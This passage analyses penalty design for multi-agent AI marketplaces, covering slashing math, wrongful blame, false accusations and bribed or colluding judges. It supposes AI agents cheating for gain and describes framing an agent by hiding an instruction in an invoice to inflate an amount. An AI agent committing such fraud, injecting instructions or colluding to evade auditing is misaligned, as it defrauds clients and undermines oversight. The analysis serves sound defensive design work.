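Suppose a job has three agents, and the investigator names the right one 53.5% of the time, as the best method did in the first tests on Who&When, with its errors split evenly between the other two. Suppose also that another agent's mistake has already made the job certain to fail, so there will be an investigation whatever B does. If B stays honest, it has about a 23% chance of being blamed, which is half of 46.5%. If B cheats, and its cheating becomes the fault the investigator should find, that chance rises to 53.5%. The required penalty is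 then g ÷ (0.535 − 0.2325), or about 3.3g. Without wrongful slashes, it would be about 1.9g.

| Investigator's accuracy | Chance of blaming innocent B | Penalty needed if innocent agents are safe | Penalty needed with wrongful slashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 2.5g | 10g |
| 53.5% | 23% | 1.9g | 3.3g |
| 70% | 15% | 1.4g | 1.8g |
| 90% | 5% | 1.1g | 1.2g |

At an accuracy of one in three, the investigator is guessing, and no penalty deters cheating.

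The result also depends on which agent is wrongly blamed. Huang and colleagues note that simple audits tend to blame the last agent to touch the answer. If every wrong finding blamed A, its chance of being wrongly slashed would be 46.5%, and deterring A would take a penalty of about 14g.

These figures apply to jobs that are going to fail anyway. If other agents' errors cause only 2% of jobs to fail and B can't tell which, f is about 0.5% and the required penalty stays close to 1.9g. An operator that can tell a job is going to fail has more reason to cheat, because it may be blamed even if it doesn't.

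### Whether honest work still pays

A penalty large enough to deter cheating may also drive honest agents away. An honest operator will take the job only if

fee − cost of the work − cost of locking up the stake − f × B<sub>s</sub> ≥ what it could earn elsewhere

Suppose B charges $2 for work that costs it $1, and other agents' errors cause 2% of jobs to fail. With the 53.5%-accurate investigator, B has a 0.465% chance of being wrongly slashed on each job. A $2,000 penalty would then cost an honest B an average of $9.30 per job, more than four times its fee. Ignoring other costs, B avoids a loss only if the penalty is at most about $215.

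Deterring B from fraud that earns it a $5,400 share of the overpayment would take a penalty of about $10,200, and wrongful slashes would then cost B about $47 per job. At a two-dollar fee, no penalty can both deter the fraud and leave honest work worthwhile. Limiting what B can gain would be cheaper. A $215 penalty deters gains of up to about $114, so A could accept B's figure for small invoices and have someone else confirm large ones.

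B also suffers from its partners' mistakes. If they doom 10% of jobs instead of 2%, B's expected loss from wrongful slashes is five times as high. Careful operators will avoid careless partners, which is useful, but they may also avoid newcomers whose error rates nobody knows. The voucher, S, has the same problem, because it can test B but has no control over A or C.

TRUST includes a similar condition for auditors. With its example figures, honest auditors profit only if the reward for a vote that agrees with the consensus exceeds 1.71, and Huang and colleagues set it at 6.

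### False accusations

An accuser may want the reward, a refund for work that was fine, or the removal of a competitor. The motive hardly matters if the accusation consists of proof. In an early slashing design, the Ethereum Foundation (2014) gave whoever exposed the offender a third of the forfeited reward. Such a payment is fairly safe when the proof is two contradictory signatures, because nobody can forge them. It is riskier to reward successful accusations of poor work, since false ones sometimes succeed.

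A deposit can make false accusations unprofitable. If a false accusation succeeds with probability w and brings the accuser r, the deposit must be at least

w × r ÷ (1 − w)

With a 23% chance of success and a $500 reward, that is about $150. An honest reporter with a 53.5% chance would still expect to gain almost $200, before the cost of finding the fault.

The deposit works less well against competitors. If getting B slashed is worth another $2,000 to a rival, the deposit has to rise to about $750 to deter it. The honest reporter would then lose $80 on average and stay silent, so a single deposit can't deter the rival without also deterring outsiders who report real faults. The rules could instead return the deposit when the evidence is insufficient and take it only when the accuser made something up. Judges would then have to decide whether the accuser lied, which is harder than deciding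 whether the accusation succeeded.

### Framing another agent

A signature protects B from a forged message, but not from a message designed to make it fail. Another agent could send B an altered invoice, or hide an instruction in the invoice to add a zero to the amount. B would then sign the wrong figure, and its signature would look like strong evidence that it was at fault. B can defend itself only if it kept the file it received and can prove who sent it, so it should refuse unsigned inputs for jobs where it has a stake.

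The log can be used to frame an agent if whoever writes an entry also chooses which agent it names. Microsoft's audit service accepts entries that identify the agent in an ordinary text field. The specification bars agents from writing to audit storage directly and recommends access controls, but a compromised component with write permission could still record an action that B never took. Requiring B to sign each entry about its own actions would prevent this, unless B's key were stolen.

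### Collusion among judges

Choosing judges at random makes a panel harder to control. If 20% of the pool is colluding, the colluders have a majority on about 10% of three-judge panels and 3% of seven-judge panels. If 40% are colluding, the figures are 35% and 29%, so a larger panel helps much less.

An operator could enter the auditor pool under many names. TRUST makes this expensive by selecting auditors in proportion to their stakes, but it also weights their votes by stake. An auditor who stakes ten times as much as another has roughly ten times the chance of selection and, if selected, ten times the voting power. Giving selected auditors equal votes would remove the advantage in voting power.

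Vitalik Buterin described in 2015 how a briber may be able to corrupt a vote without paying anything. The briber promises to compensate each judge who votes for the false verdict, but only if that verdict loses. With TRUST's figures and a 50% slashing probability, a judge who votes falsely when the truth wins gets −4 on average instead of 6, so a promise of slightly more than 10 makes voting falsely the better choice whatever the other judges do. If everyone accepts, the false verdict wins, the system rewards the judges for agreeing, and the briber owes nothing. The judges have to believe the promise, but the briber can make it credible by locking the money in a smart contract. An appeal to a separate panel makes the attack more expensive because the briber must be ready to compensate those judges too.

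### Limiting the harm from a wrong finding

The simplest protection is to delay the slash until the appeal period ends. B can't withdraw the stake during that time, but the client has to wait for compensation.

Suspending B can limit further harm during that time, which is sensible if B may be stealing passwords, but it also penalizes B before a verdict. If B earns $50 a day in profit, a two-week suspension costs it $700, so a rival could harm B with an accusation it expects to lose. The suspension should cover only the kind of work in dispute and end on a fixed date. For accusations without strong initial evidence, the accuser's deposit should cover B's lost profit.

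Taking only part of the stake reduces the harm from each mistake, but if the system takes half in every case, the stake has to double to deter as much. Partial slashes work better when their size depends on the evidence. Suppose the 53.5% investigator can separate strong findings from weak ones, and makes a strong finding against B 35% of the time if B is guilty and 5% if B is innocent. The table compares slashing on every finding with two stricter rules.

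| When the system slashes B | If guilty | If innocent | Penalty needed | Honest B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any finding against it | 53.5% | 23.3% | 3.3g | 0.77g |
| Only on a strong finding | 35% | 5% | 3.3g | 0.17g |
| Only if a second, independent investigation agrees | 28.6% | 5.4% | 4.3g | 0.23g |

Weak findings fall almost equally on guilty and innocent agents, so ignoring them barely changes the required penalty, but it cuts an honest agent's expected loss by more than three-quarters. A weak finding can still justify closer checks on B. The second investigation helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so running the same model again would help much less.

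Some slashes will be wrong, and the system needs a way to reverse them. It can't return money it has already destroyed or paid to a client that has disappeared. Huang and colleagues set aside 5% of TRUST's fees for disputes and slashing, and a fund like this could repay agents that win an appeal.

Restoring a reputation is more complicated. If B's slash also lowered S's score, and that caused another newcomer to lose access, a reversal has to undo all three changes. Microsoft's list of events for Agent Hypervisor includes creating a vouch, attributing a fault and executing a slash, but not reversing a slash. The system would need to record which penalties followed from which finding, and even then it couldn't restore the jobs the newcomer missed.
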